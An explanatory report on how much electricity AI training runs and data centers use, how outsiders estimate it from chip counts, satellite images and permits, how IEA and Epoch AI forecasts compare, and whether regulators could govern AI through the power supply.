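# AI's electricity demand, nuclear power deals and the governance of computing

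## Background: how AI uses electricity and why regulators look at its supply

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialized chips in large buildings called data centers, and the chips use electricity whenever they are running. In the field, *compute* means both this computing work and the chips that do it. By mid-2026, AI compute drew tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's peak use, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026). Supplying that much power involves power plants, transmission lines, utilities and the public bodies that regulate them. Some people who work on AI policy therefore ask whether governments could use the electricity supply to oversee AI.

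### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which something uses electricity. Energy is the amount it uses over time. The Department of Energy's *Transforming the Nation's Electricity System* (2017) defines the kilowatt-hour, the unit on a household bill, as power multiplied by hours. A gigawatt (GW) is a million kilowatts, and a data center that draws 1 GW through all 8,760 hours of a year uses

1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 gigawatt-hours = 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh).

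Annual electricity use can also be converted to average power. Seattle uses about 9 TWh a year, an average of about 1 GW, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. For a smaller site, the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) equates drawing 100 megawatts (MW) all year with the electricity use of roughly 80,000 American households.

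A site's annual energy use determines how much fuel it burns and most of what it pays, while its power demand determines whether the wires and power plants can serve it on the hottest afternoon of the summer. A site that drew 1 GW for half the year and nothing for the other half would use 4.38 TWh but still need a 1 GW connection.

### From the power plant to the chip

Power plants feed electricity into the transmission system, the high-voltage lines that carry it over long distances. *Electricity Delivery and its Environmental Impacts*, a primer from the US Environmental Protection Agency, explains that high voltage reduces losses in the wires. At substations, transformers lower the voltage, and distribution lines carry the electricity to homes and most businesses. Some very large customers, including those in heavy industry, bypass distribution and buy directly from the transmission system,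 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity* (2025). The largest AI campuses are customers of this kind. A utility's meter marks the boundary between the grid and the customer, so generation on the customer's side is called "behind the meter".

After the meter, the electricity goes through several more conversions, each of which wastes some of it. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026) give the loss at each stage in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*. Distribution within the campus loses 2–3% of the energy. The uninterruptible power supply, a set of converters and batteries that keeps the computers running through a fault until standby generators start, loses another 2–4%. Power supply units in each rack (a cabinet of servers) lose 4–6%, and voltage regulators on the circuit boards lose 8–12% as they lower the voltage to less than one volt. Together, these losses leave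 roughly 77–85% of the electricity on this path for the chips.

The chips turn practically all the electricity they use into heat, and removing the heat takes more electricity. AI data centers are unusually hard to cool because their chips sit so close together. A standard Nvidia rack with 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, the main type of AI chip) uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, and Mughees and colleagues give 190 to 230 kilowatts for a newer model. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates mounted on the chips and release the heat outdoors.

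Estimates of the overhead vary. Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026), in *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, attribute about 40% of electricity use to cooling, but their figure describes data centers in general, many of which are older and less efficient than a new AI site. Engineers usually express the overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the energy the whole facility uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Mughees and colleagues assume a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2, which means 9 to 17% of the facility's energy goes to cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI uses 1.4, or about 29%, for a data center at peak operation, and a peak figure can reasonably be higher than an annual average.

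Besides GPUs, the computing equipment also includes ordinary processors, storage and networking. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that GPUs account for about 40% of all the power an AI data center uses. A site therefore needs about 2.5 watts of *facility power*, the total it draws, for each watt its GPUs use.

### Training, experiments and inference

Training builds a model by running it on vast amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting it. Ostrovsky reports that training a recent leading model takes around 10^26 calculations. Thousands of chips, or hundreds of thousands in the largest runs, work in sync for days or months. From hour to hour, the load is close to that of a steady factory, but Mughees and colleagues note that when the chips pause to exchange results or save their progress, power can fall from nearly full to a floor of 20–25% within seconds and recover just as fast.

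Inference means running the finished model for its users. Electricity use rises and falls with their activity over the day and the week. A training run can pause and resume from a saved copy, but users will not wait for an answer until the grid has spare power.

Experiments get less attention than final training runs or inference. Before a company trains the model it will release, it tests ideas at smaller scale, generates artificial data and trains models that it never publishes. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs took 9.6% of research and development (R&D) compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. These estimates have wide error bars and measure money. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the split in calculations could differ. Still, the finding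 complicates any rule aimed at "training". OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The final run that produces a named model was therefore probably a small share of the total, and an electricity bill would not separate it from the rest.

### Who owns the computers and who buys the power

The best-known AI developers mostly do not own the machines they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies, which own data centers and lease out capacity. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave among their suppliers. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to parent companies that own huge numbers of machines. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) has its own data centers, and its parent SpaceX now rents some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google.

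Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Whoever runs a data center normally arranges its electricity, so those companies sign most of the large power contracts, even where OpenAI or Anthropic uses the chips. This may change, since both developers are reportedly interested in owning hardware. For now, regulators have to ask one company what a model can do and another where the power goes. Outsiders often cannot tell who is using the compute inside a finished building.

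In much of the United States, a utility has a legal monopoly on selling electricity within its territory. In return, it must serve all customers there at rates that a state or local regulator approves. A grid operator keeps the supply of electricity equal to demand, minute by minute, because a shortfall can cause blackouts and a surplus can damage equipment. In some regions the utility is also the grid operator, while in others the operator is an independent organization that owns neither the power plants nor the lines, as Resources for the Future's *Electricity 101* explains. The largest such organization in the United States, PJM, covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and wholesale markets, though its authority does not cover most of the Texas grid. States have most of the authority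 over retail rates and where plants are built.

Lawson and colleagues describe three ways for a data center to get its electricity:

- It can buy from the local utility like any other customer, which is the most common arrangement.
- It can sign a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to buy a particular plant's output. The plant delivers its electricity to the grid, and the data center takes electricity from the grid in a separate transaction, possibly a long way off.
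- It can build or buy its own generation behind the meter.

Only the third necessarily connects a data center physically to a particular plant. Under the second, a company can buy a plant's output while its chips run on whatever mix of power the local grid carries.

### Compute governance and the case for looking at electricity

*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines compute governance as "using compute as a lever to pursue AI policy goals". Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give the fullest statement of the idea in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone who has a copy of data, an algorithm or a trained model can make another, but chips are physical objects, so authorities can detect large clusters of them, keep people from using them, and count them. The supply chain is also extremely concentrated, with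 one company, TSMC of Taiwan, making most of the world's advanced AI chips. Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties could help governments see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets compute and for what, and enforce rules.

Governments usually control computing through the narrow supply chain for chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But an export rule applies mainly when a chip changes hands. The chip then runs for years, perhaps in a different country or for a different customer, and needs electricity throughout. Power use is already part of the argument that large clusters are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, in servers that use 10.2 kW for every eight chips, need more than 25 MW before cooling, and a building on that scale needs permits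 and has to arrange a power supply.

Only some of the arguments for regulating AI through chips also apply to electricity, so the case for regulating AI through electricity needs its own evidence. Electricity is easy to measure, and a utility may be the only seller in its territory, but no company dominates the world's supply the way TSMC dominates advanced chipmaking. Electricity is the same product in every country, whether it comes from gas turbines, solar panels or reactors, and a data center receives it in the same form as a steel mill.

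A regulator might hope to use the electricity supply to identify large data centers, control how fast they grow, influence where they are built, and interrupt their operation. It is an open question whether any of these would work.

*Seeing large sites.* A company that wants hundreds of megawatts from the grid has to apply for them, and the cooling equipment outside a big AI data center is visible in satellite images. However, Lawson and colleagues report that the United States has no comprehensive statistics on data centers' electricity consumption, and that only nine of 50 facilities replied to a pilot survey by the federal energy statistics agency. Operators could also hide a site underground or inside another industrial plant. A further question is whether a regulator who had found a site could tell from its electricity use if it was training a model, serving one or doing something unrelated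 to AI.

*Pacing growth.* In many places the grid already slows construction. A data center takes 18 to 36 months to build, while the grid work can take 5 to 10 years, according to *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026). These delays come from queues, equipment shortages and engineering studies, and nobody designed them with AI risk in mind. It is uncertain whether a government could use them to slow growth deliberately. Developers can get around a slow connection. For example, xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW site into operation in 122 days.

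*Steering location* looks easier, because developers already go where they can get power. Song and colleagues give lead times for getting power of ten years in Tokyo, seven in Virginia, two and a half in Dallas and two in Mumbai. Distance from users is rarely an obstacle. A signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12 milliseconds, by Epoch AI's calculation, while a model may take ten seconds to write a long answer. A country that attached conditions to its electricity might get well-supervised data centers, but because developers are mobile, it might instead lose them to a neighbor that imposed no conditions.

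*Interrupting* a site's power is the most drastic of the four. Grid operators can already curtail some data centers, ordering them to use less power when supplies run short. In Texas this flexibility helped bring the forecast summer peak for 2026 down 3.7 GW from the year before, Lawson and colleagues report. Sastry and colleagues note in a footnote that whoever possesses a chip can prevent others from using it by disconnecting its power. But the data center's operator possesses the chips. A utility cuts the supply from outside the building, and batteries and generators inside can take over. In July 2024 a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia led data centers to move about 1.5 GW of demand from the grid to backup systems meant to keep the computers running. A regulator would have to know how long the backup fuel lasts, what else the building serves (a hospital's records, for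 instance), and whether the developer keeps a copy of the model somewhere else. It would also need the legal authority to order a cut for reasons unrelated to the grid.

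## Estimating the power that a training run or a data center needs

Companies seldom publish how much power a training run used, but outsiders can estimate it from the number of calculations in the run, its length and the type of chip. For a finished data center, they can also estimate power from the cooling equipment around it and the generators listed in its permits. The two methods use different evidence, so comparing their results can reveal mistakes in either.

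### From operations to megawatts

Researchers measure training in floating-point operations, each of which is a basic calculation such as multiplying two numbers. Chip makers advertise a peak speed in operations per second. Real runs fall well short of it, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Large runs typically achieve 30–40% of peak, according to EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit. The estimate takes two steps:

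chips = total operations ÷ (run time × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved)

facility power = chips × facility power per chip

Suppose a company wants to perform 5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days on Nvidia H100s, a chip that began shipping in late 2022. Grok 4's training run, the largest known to Epoch AI, used a tenth as many operations. The example falls between the rough figures that *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives for a leading model of 2026 (1.3 × 10^27) and one of 2028 (2 × 10^28).

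1. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run needs about 5.8 × 10^20 operations per second.
2. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second when it works with 16-bit numbers. At 40% of peak it delivers 4 × 10^14, so the run needs about 1.45 million chips.
3. At 1.4 kW of facility power per chip, 1.45 million chips need about 2 GW.

The 1.4 kW figure may be too low. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, but its share of a full server's draw is 1,275 watts, and adding 10% for cooling gives 1.4 kW. Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses the same method, multiplying the chip's rated power by the number of chips, an allowance for the rest of the hardware, and PUE. EPRI rounds up to 1.5 kW, which matches xAI's first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, where 100,000 H100s had a peak demand of about 150 MW. The more recent formulas in Epoch AI's *Methodology* add 14% for network switches and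 other equipment outside the servers, and use a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 at peak load. On those assumptions, each H100 needs 1.7 to 2.0 kW, and the example run needs 2.5 to 3 GW.

Grok 3, which xAI trained at Colossus 1, provides a check on the formula. EPRI puts its training at roughly 4 × 10^26 operations over perhaps 120 days. From those figures, the formula gives about 96,000 chips and 135 MW, close to the 100,000 chips and 150 MW at the site. The match on chips is weaker evidence than it seems, because analysts often infer an undisclosed operation count from the hardware and the run time.

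Every input multiplies or divides the result, so errors compound. If the example run achieved 30% of peak rather than 40%, it would need 2.7 GW. If the company could wait 200 days, it would need 1 GW and half as many chips.

### The same run on newer chips

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, lists Nvidia's GB300 at 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 2.12 kW of "all-in" power per chip. The example run would take about 580,000 of these chips and 1.2 GW. Each GB300 uses 1.5 times as much power as an H100 but is 2.5 times as fast.

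Overhead matters as much for the GB300 as it did for the H100. Multiplying the GB300's 1,400-watt rating by 2.44, Epoch AI's general ratio of facility power to chip rating, would give 3.4 kW per chip and bring the total back to 2 GW. Epoch AI derived that ratio from an earlier rack, the GB200, so a figure for the GB300 itself is probably more accurate. Still, the gap between the two estimates is large enough to cancel out the whole improvement from one chip generation to the next.

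Using Nvidia's quoted peak speed in the formula can also give half the true power. Nvidia's specifications for a rack of 72 GB300s work out to 5 × 10^15 operations per second per chip, double the SemiAnalysis figure. Nvidia normally quotes speeds "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its calculations. Epoch AI halves such figures because, as far as its researchers know, most leading training runs do not use that mode.

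The format of the numbers makes an even bigger difference. A chip can store a number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8, and it handles the shorter numbers at least twice as fast. Most models were still using 16 bits in 2025, but Epoch AI's researchers now believe that most leading runs use 8. For Vera Rubin, the generation after the GB300, Nvidia specifies a 100 MW site with 40,000 chips, which is 2.5 kW each, and a total speed of 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits or 7 × 10^20 at 8 bits. Applying the formula to all three chips at 40% of peak gives:

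| Chip | Power per chip | With 16-bit numbers | With 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 kW | 1.45 million chips, 2.0 GW | 720,000 chips, 1.0 GW |
| GB300 | 2.12 kW | 580,000 chips, 1.2 GW | 290,000 chips, 0.6 GW |
| Vera Rubin | 2.5 kW | 360,000 chips, 0.9 GW | 83,000 chips, 0.2 GW |

The right-hand column is optimistic because, as EPRI cautions, training in a less precise format may work less well or achieve a smaller share of peak speed. But training is clearly moving toward less precise formats, and Nvidia designed its Rubin chip for them. SemiAnalysis explains that Rubin's circuits for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers are twice as wide as its predecessor's, but its circuits for 16-bit numbers are not, and at 16 bits the chip is only 1.6 times as fast.

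Efficiency improves more slowly when the number format stays the same. Across 47 chips from 2010 to 2023, operations per unit of energy rose 26% a year. Across nine widely used AI chips since 2019, they rose 40% a year, though the margin of error is wide because the sample is small. Nvidia's B200 came two years after the H100 and was 62% more efficient, a gain of 27% a year. EPRI cites an estimate that processors of the present kind could become 50 to 1,000 times more efficient before reaching physical limits, which would allow at least a decade of improvement at current rates.

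A regulatory threshold set in megawatts goes out of date as chips improve and training moves to lower-precision numbers. A run of 10^26 operations in 100 days takes about 40 MW on H100s with 16-bit numbers. The same run might take 4 MW on Vera Rubin chips with 8-bit numbers, about as much as a few thousand American homes use.

### The forecast for 2030

In August 2025 Epoch AI and EPRI used the same relationships to forecast the power of the largest training run. More operations require more power, while better chips and longer runs reduce it, since a longer run spreads its operations over more days. The growth in power is therefore the growth in training compute divided by the growth in the other two. If compute grows 4.5 times a year, efficiency 1.4 times and run length 1.15 times, then

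4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15) ≈ 2.8,

and power grows 2.8 times a year.

That is near the top of the published range. The forecasters assumed that compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 to 4.9 a year, with 4.2 as their central figure. They also assumed that efficiency would improve by 33% to 52% a year and that runs would lengthen by 10% to 20% a year. The higher efficiency figure includes one extra doubling over five years from the move to 8-bit numbers. They drew values at random from these ranges many times and found that power demand would grow by a median factor of 2.6 a year, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 2.2 and 2.9. They concluded that the largest run would need 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030.

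The starting point matters nearly as much as the growth rate. EPRI describes the baseline as around 100 MW in early 2025, but its result follows from a baseline of about 80 MW, the value of the trend line fitted to past models. Over five years, 80 MW grows to 4.1 GW at 2.2 times a year and to 16.4 GW at 2.9 times a year. The forecasters used a trend line instead of the single largest run because one record is an unreliable basis for a forecast. Had they started from Grok 3's 150 MW, the same growth rates would have given 8 to 31 GW.

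The assumption about run length is the weakest of the three. Leading runs had been getting about 50% longer each year, and many now last around 100 days. This growth cannot continue for long, because a company that trains for too long loses to a rival that starts later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI has since estimated that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile and that developers will reach that limit around 2027. Power demand will then accelerate if developers buy chips faster to keep compute growing at the old rate, but not if they let compute grow more slowly. The forecast's higher figures depend on the first choice, and the forecasters say that the second is possible. They also offer a simpler projection in which power keeps growing at its historical rate of 2.2 times a year.

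Most importantly, the forecast does not consider whether anyone can supply the electricity. It estimates how much power developers would want if nothing limited them, and Epoch AI says in its own summary that growth on this scale may not be feasible by 2030, especially at the upper end. Developers could run out of money first, since a single training cluster might cost hundreds of billions of dollars by then. Splitting a run across several sites would ease the strain on any one grid connection but would not reduce the total power needed.

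Later evidence fits the lower half of the range better. In July 2026 Ostrovsky wrote that training power had roughly doubled every year, and that runs could require 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continued. Direct evidence on individual runs is scarce because developers disclose little about them, which makes estimates for runs harder to check than estimates for data centers.

### Measuring a site from satellite images and permits

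Because the electricity ends up as heat, the capacity of the cooling equipment has to roughly match the electrical load. At a modern AI site most of this equipment stands on the roof or around the walls. Epoch AI's analysts buy satellite images sharp enough to show individual fans, and estimate each cooling unit's capacity from the type of unit and the number and size of its fans. For this they use a statistical model built on the specifications of several hundred products. Then they calculate:

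IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power for the computing equipment alone. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, from which the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 MW using standard conversions.

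Permits alone can also indicate how much power a site needs. Data centers usually have diesel generators for emergencies, and because these pollute the air, the operator needs a permit that states their number and size. Operators often buy enough generators to carry the full load, so the generators' combined capacity suggests the site's peak power. This method is becoming less reliable because the largest AI sites increasingly install backup for much less than the full load. Permits also describe plans, which change, so they may not match what a photograph shows on the ground.

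The best estimates combine several kinds of evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI used six sources, including direct reports of capacity and its own calculations from cooling and chips. The resulting figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 1,000 MW, that means a range of about 700 to 1,400 MW. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. The method does not work at all for some buildings, such as those of Amazon's standard design, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious fans outside.

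Satellite images are still a valuable check on what companies say. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as verification independent of permits and company publications. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling at Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site, when it was supposed to have reached 1 GW.

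### The largest sites and the growth of the record

Colossus 2 has since taken the lead. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest known AI data centers in late November 2026. The facility figures are based on Epoch AI's general rule that a site's total power is 20–50% above its IT power.

| Site | Owner | IT power | Facility power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1.25 GW | 1.5–1.9 GW | 1,475,000 |
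| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1.04 GW | 1.2–1.6 GW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 0.82 GW | 1.0–1.2 GW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 0.68 GW | 0.8–1.0 GW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 0.64 GW | 0.8–1.0 GW | 769,000 |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, and Epoch AI compares chips by their peak speed with 8-bit numbers. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity, because its chips, which Amazon designs, do less computation per watt. The ranking also changes quickly. At the start of November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW.

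Colossus 2 happens to have almost exactly the 1.45 million H100-equivalents in the worked example. If SpaceXAI gave the whole site to one run and achieved 40% of peak 16-bit throughput, it could finish 5 × 10^27 operations in about 100 days. The site's 1.5–1.9 GW of facility power falls between the 2 GW calculated for H100s and the 1.2 GW for GB300s, which is some evidence that the two methods agree.

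Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven. This means power grew about 2.3 times a year and computing capacity about 3.3 times. The ratio implies that computing per watt improved by about 43% a year, close to the 40% that Epoch AI found for leading chips. The growth in power is also near the bottom of the 2.2–2.9 range in the 2030 forecast, although that forecast is for training runs rather than sites, and the site records cover only two years.

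The computing trend has held up since Epoch AI published it in June. Its list of record holders starts with a Google site in Nebraska, which had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and includes Colossus 1 with 100,000 that September and New Carlisle with 300,000 in June 2025. Colossus 2 now has 1,475,000. That is almost four doublings from Colossus 1 in under 27 months, or one every seven months.

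Power may not keep pace. If the record kept doubling every ten months from Colossus 2's current level, it would pass 4 GW of IT power in the spring of 2028. The largest project that Epoch AI tracks, Fairwater Wisconsin, should be complete by then, at about 2.3 GW. Epoch AI's list includes only sites where construction has begun. Companies can now go from empty land to an operating data center in under two years, so a larger project could still be ready in time, but it would have to start soon.

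### Common mistakes with power figures

A site's average power draw is usually lower than its capacity, though people often confuse the two. At the sites that Epoch AI tracks, the average is typically 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. The 2 GW example run would use 4.9 TWh in 100 days at full power, but 2.9 to 3.9 TWh at those rates. Chips running at 40% of peak speed use far more than 40% of their rated power, because a chip that is waiting for data keeps drawing current. EPRI cites an average of around 70% of rated power for AI servers.

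Planned capacity is easy to mistake for operating capacity, partly because announcements tend to give the final size of a campus that will open in stages over several years. Meta has spoken of up to 5 GW for Hyperion, its site in Louisiana. Epoch AI projects 1.6 GW of IT power there by 2028, and in April 2026 it estimated that the site had no working AI chips. Careful forecasts can also be too early. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) predicted that five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026, including Colossus 2 in February and Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia, now called Fairwater Atlanta, in March. In April Colossus 2 had little more than a third of the computing capacity it has now. Fairwater Atlanta was still short of 1 GW in late November, even with the highest allowance for overhead.

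Many published figures do not make clear whether they cover only the computers (IT power) or the whole facility (facility power). OpenAI has disclosed that it used 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* concludes that this most likely means IT power. If so, the facilities needed around 2.5 GW in total, assuming a typical overhead of 30%. If OpenAI meant facility power, its computers had only about 1.5 GW. Epoch AI's own publications use both measures. Its 2025 predictions about the 1 GW mark concern facility power, while its 2026 rankings use IT power, so a site can reach 1 GW of facility power months before it reaches 1 GW of IT power.

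## Judging forecasts of AI's total electricity demand

*Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), a report from the intergovernmental International Energy Agency (IEA), projects that the world's data centers will use about 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. The IEA separately expects world electricity use to reach 33,600 TWh by then, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, so data centers would account for nearly 3% of it. AI-focused data centers, which have large numbers of servers built around AI chips, would slightly more than triple their use over the same period, to 465 TWh.

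The IEA's 2030 figures imply that growth in data centers' electricity use will slow. In 2025 data centers used 17% more electricity than the year before, and AI-focused sites used 50% more, while total world demand grew 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. To reach the 2030 figures, electricity use needs to grow only 14% a year across all data centers and about 25% a year at AI-focused sites. If use at AI-focused sites kept growing 50% a year, they alone would use more than 1,100 TWh in 2030, more than the IEA expects for all data centers.

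### How the IEA builds its projection

The method comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory whose researchers developed it over two decades. It starts from equipment. Market-research firms estimate how many servers manufacturers have shipped and will ship over roughly the next five years. From those shipments and the typical life of a server, the IEA's modelers work out how many servers are running in a given year. They then estimate the average power of each:

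average power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilization + idle power

Utilization is the share of a server's computing capacity in use. A hypothetical server that draws 3 kW when idle and 10 kW at most would average 6.5 kW at 50% utilization. The modelers add the power used by storage and network equipment, then multiply by PUE, the overhead ratio for cooling and power conversion. With a PUE of 1.3, the hypothetical server alone would account for about 74 megawatt-hours a year. At 80% utilization it would account for about 98, so an error in utilization alone can change the result by about a third.

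AI chips drive the growth, and Spencer and Singh expect shipments of them to rise 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030. Manufacturers would then ship around 20 GW of AI servers in 2030, not counting cooling. Electricity use grows faster than shipments because most of the servers shipped each year add to those already running instead of replacing old ones.

Some of the inputs are weak. The modelers take server lifetimes, power and utilization from US estimates and apply them to the whole world. Even the starting value is partly a guess. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta used 110 TWh of electricity in 2024, about a quarter of the IEA's world total for data centers that year, and the IEA had to infer Amazon's part from its water use.

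The IEA handles uncertainty with four cases:

| Case | Main assumptions | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Industry shipment projections, known bottlenecks | 945 TWh | 1,193 TWh |
| Lift-Off | Stronger AI adoption, bottlenecks ease over time | 1,008 TWh | 1,637 TWh |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for services, more efficient models and hardware | 868 TWh | 1,013 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, less investment, local delays | 833 TWh | 942 TWh |

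The range for 2030 is narrow for an industry whose AI sites grew 50% last year. It was wider a year earlier, when the Lift-Off Case projected that electricity use would triple between 2024 and 2030, to roughly 1,250 TWh. Spencer and Singh lowered that case because shortages of memory chips, transformers and grid connections make very fast growth before 2030 less likely. The low end also rose. *Energy demand from AI*, the IEA's 2025 report, showed the Headwinds Case leveling off at around 700 TWh. The 2026 tables give 942 TWh for 2035, although the IEA describes this case in the text as largely unchanged. The Base Case for 2030 is the same in both editions. The IEA calls its 2035 numbers exploratory because nobody has shipment projections that far ahead.

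### Putting the estimates in one unit

Other forecasters give their figures in gigawatts. The IEA's 950 TWh a year equals an average of 108 GW, and the 485 TWh for 2025 equals an average of 55 GW.

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. It multiplies the chips' total rated power by its usual factor of 2.5 to account for the rest of the facility. The result is about a quarter of the IEA's figure for the installed capacity of all data centers, 114 GW. The IEA's 55 GW figure is average use, so comparing the 30 GW of capacity with it would wrongly suggest that AI was already more than half of data center demand.

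The two organizations roughly agree about AI's electricity use in 2025. Many of the chips in place in December had not been running in January, so the calculation should use average capacity over the year. That average was about 22 GW if AI capacity doubled during the year, as Ostrovsky's account of the trend suggests. The IEA puts data centers' average use at 48% of installed capacity, and Epoch AI puts large AI sites' use at 60–80%. At rates from 48% to 80%, 22 GW of capacity would use between 90 and 150 TWh in a year. The IEA's 2025 figure for AI-focused sites must be just under 155 TWh, since 465 TWh is slightly more than triple that figure. The comparison is rough because some AI chips are in ordinary data centers and AI-focused sites also contain ordinary servers.

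In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gave a much lower figure for the same chips, "over 10 gigawatts", based on Epoch AI's sales data. This figure most likely covers the chips alone, since dividing 30 GW by the 2.5 multiplier gives 12 GW.

For 2030, Ostrovsky writes that US AI data centers could demand 100 GW if the trend continues. A reader who had just converted the IEA's projection might conclude that American AI alone would use almost as much as the IEA expects from every data center in the world. Most of that impression comes from the units. Here are the estimates side by side, with Epoch AI's capacities converted at anything from the IEA's average use (48% worldwide, 49% in the United States) to 80%:

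| Estimate | Covers | Capacity | Average power | Energy per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | AI, world | 30 GW | 14–24 GW | 130–210 TWh |
| IEA, 2025 | All data centers, world | 114 GW | 55 GW | 485 TWh |
| IEA, 2030 | All data centers, world | 226 GW | 108 GW | 945 TWh |
| IEA, 2030 | AI-focused, world | about 110 GW | 53 GW | 465 TWh |
| IEA, 2030 | All data centers, US | 100 GW | 49 GW | 426 TWh |
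| Ostrovsky, 2030 | AI, US | 100 GW | 49–80 GW | 430–700 TWh |

The last two rows both show 100 GW of capacity, but the IEA's figure includes ordinary data centers. The IEA expects AI-focused sites to account for about half of the sector's electricity worldwide. If the same share holds in the United States, its projection for American AI is about 210 TWh, or 50 GW of capacity, which is half of Ostrovsky's figure.

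The difference between capacity and average use accounts for a factor of about two (less if AI sites run at 60–80% of capacity), and counting all data centers instead of AI alone hides another factor of two. The remaining disagreement is about growth. If half of the 30 GW at the end of 2025 was in the United States, going from 15 GW to 100 GW in five years would take growth of 46% a year, close to the 50% that the IEA reports for 2025. The IEA's Base Case has growth of 25% a year. Over five years, the gap between 46% and 25% compounds to a factor of 2.2.

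Ostrovsky's figure also allows for some slowing in growth. He writes that data center power has been doubling every year. At that rate, 15 GW would grow to 480 GW in five years, about four times the average electricity use of all American industry.

The IEA expects growth to slow mostly because of bottlenecks. The clearest is the supply of a special kind of fast memory that AI chips need. Analysts whom Spencer and Singh cite estimate that factories can make enough for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. Two years at that limit, with 20–40% added for cooling and other overhead, would bring the world from 30 GW to between 90 and 100 GW by the end of 2027. Doubling each year would bring it to 120 GW, so the memory shortage alone would leave AI capacity about a fifth below the doubling trend. The rest of the slowdown the IEA expects depends on grid connections, equipment and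 money. Whether electricity supply can keep up is a separate question from how much electricity developers want.

### A national laboratory's range for the United States

In a December 2024 report for the Department of Energy, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. It projected that they would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, which is an average of 37 to 66 GW and 6.7% to 12% of US electricity. The IEA's projected rise from 224 TWh in 2025 to 426 TWh in 2030 implies roughly 330 to 345 TWh in 2028, close to the low end of the laboratory's range.

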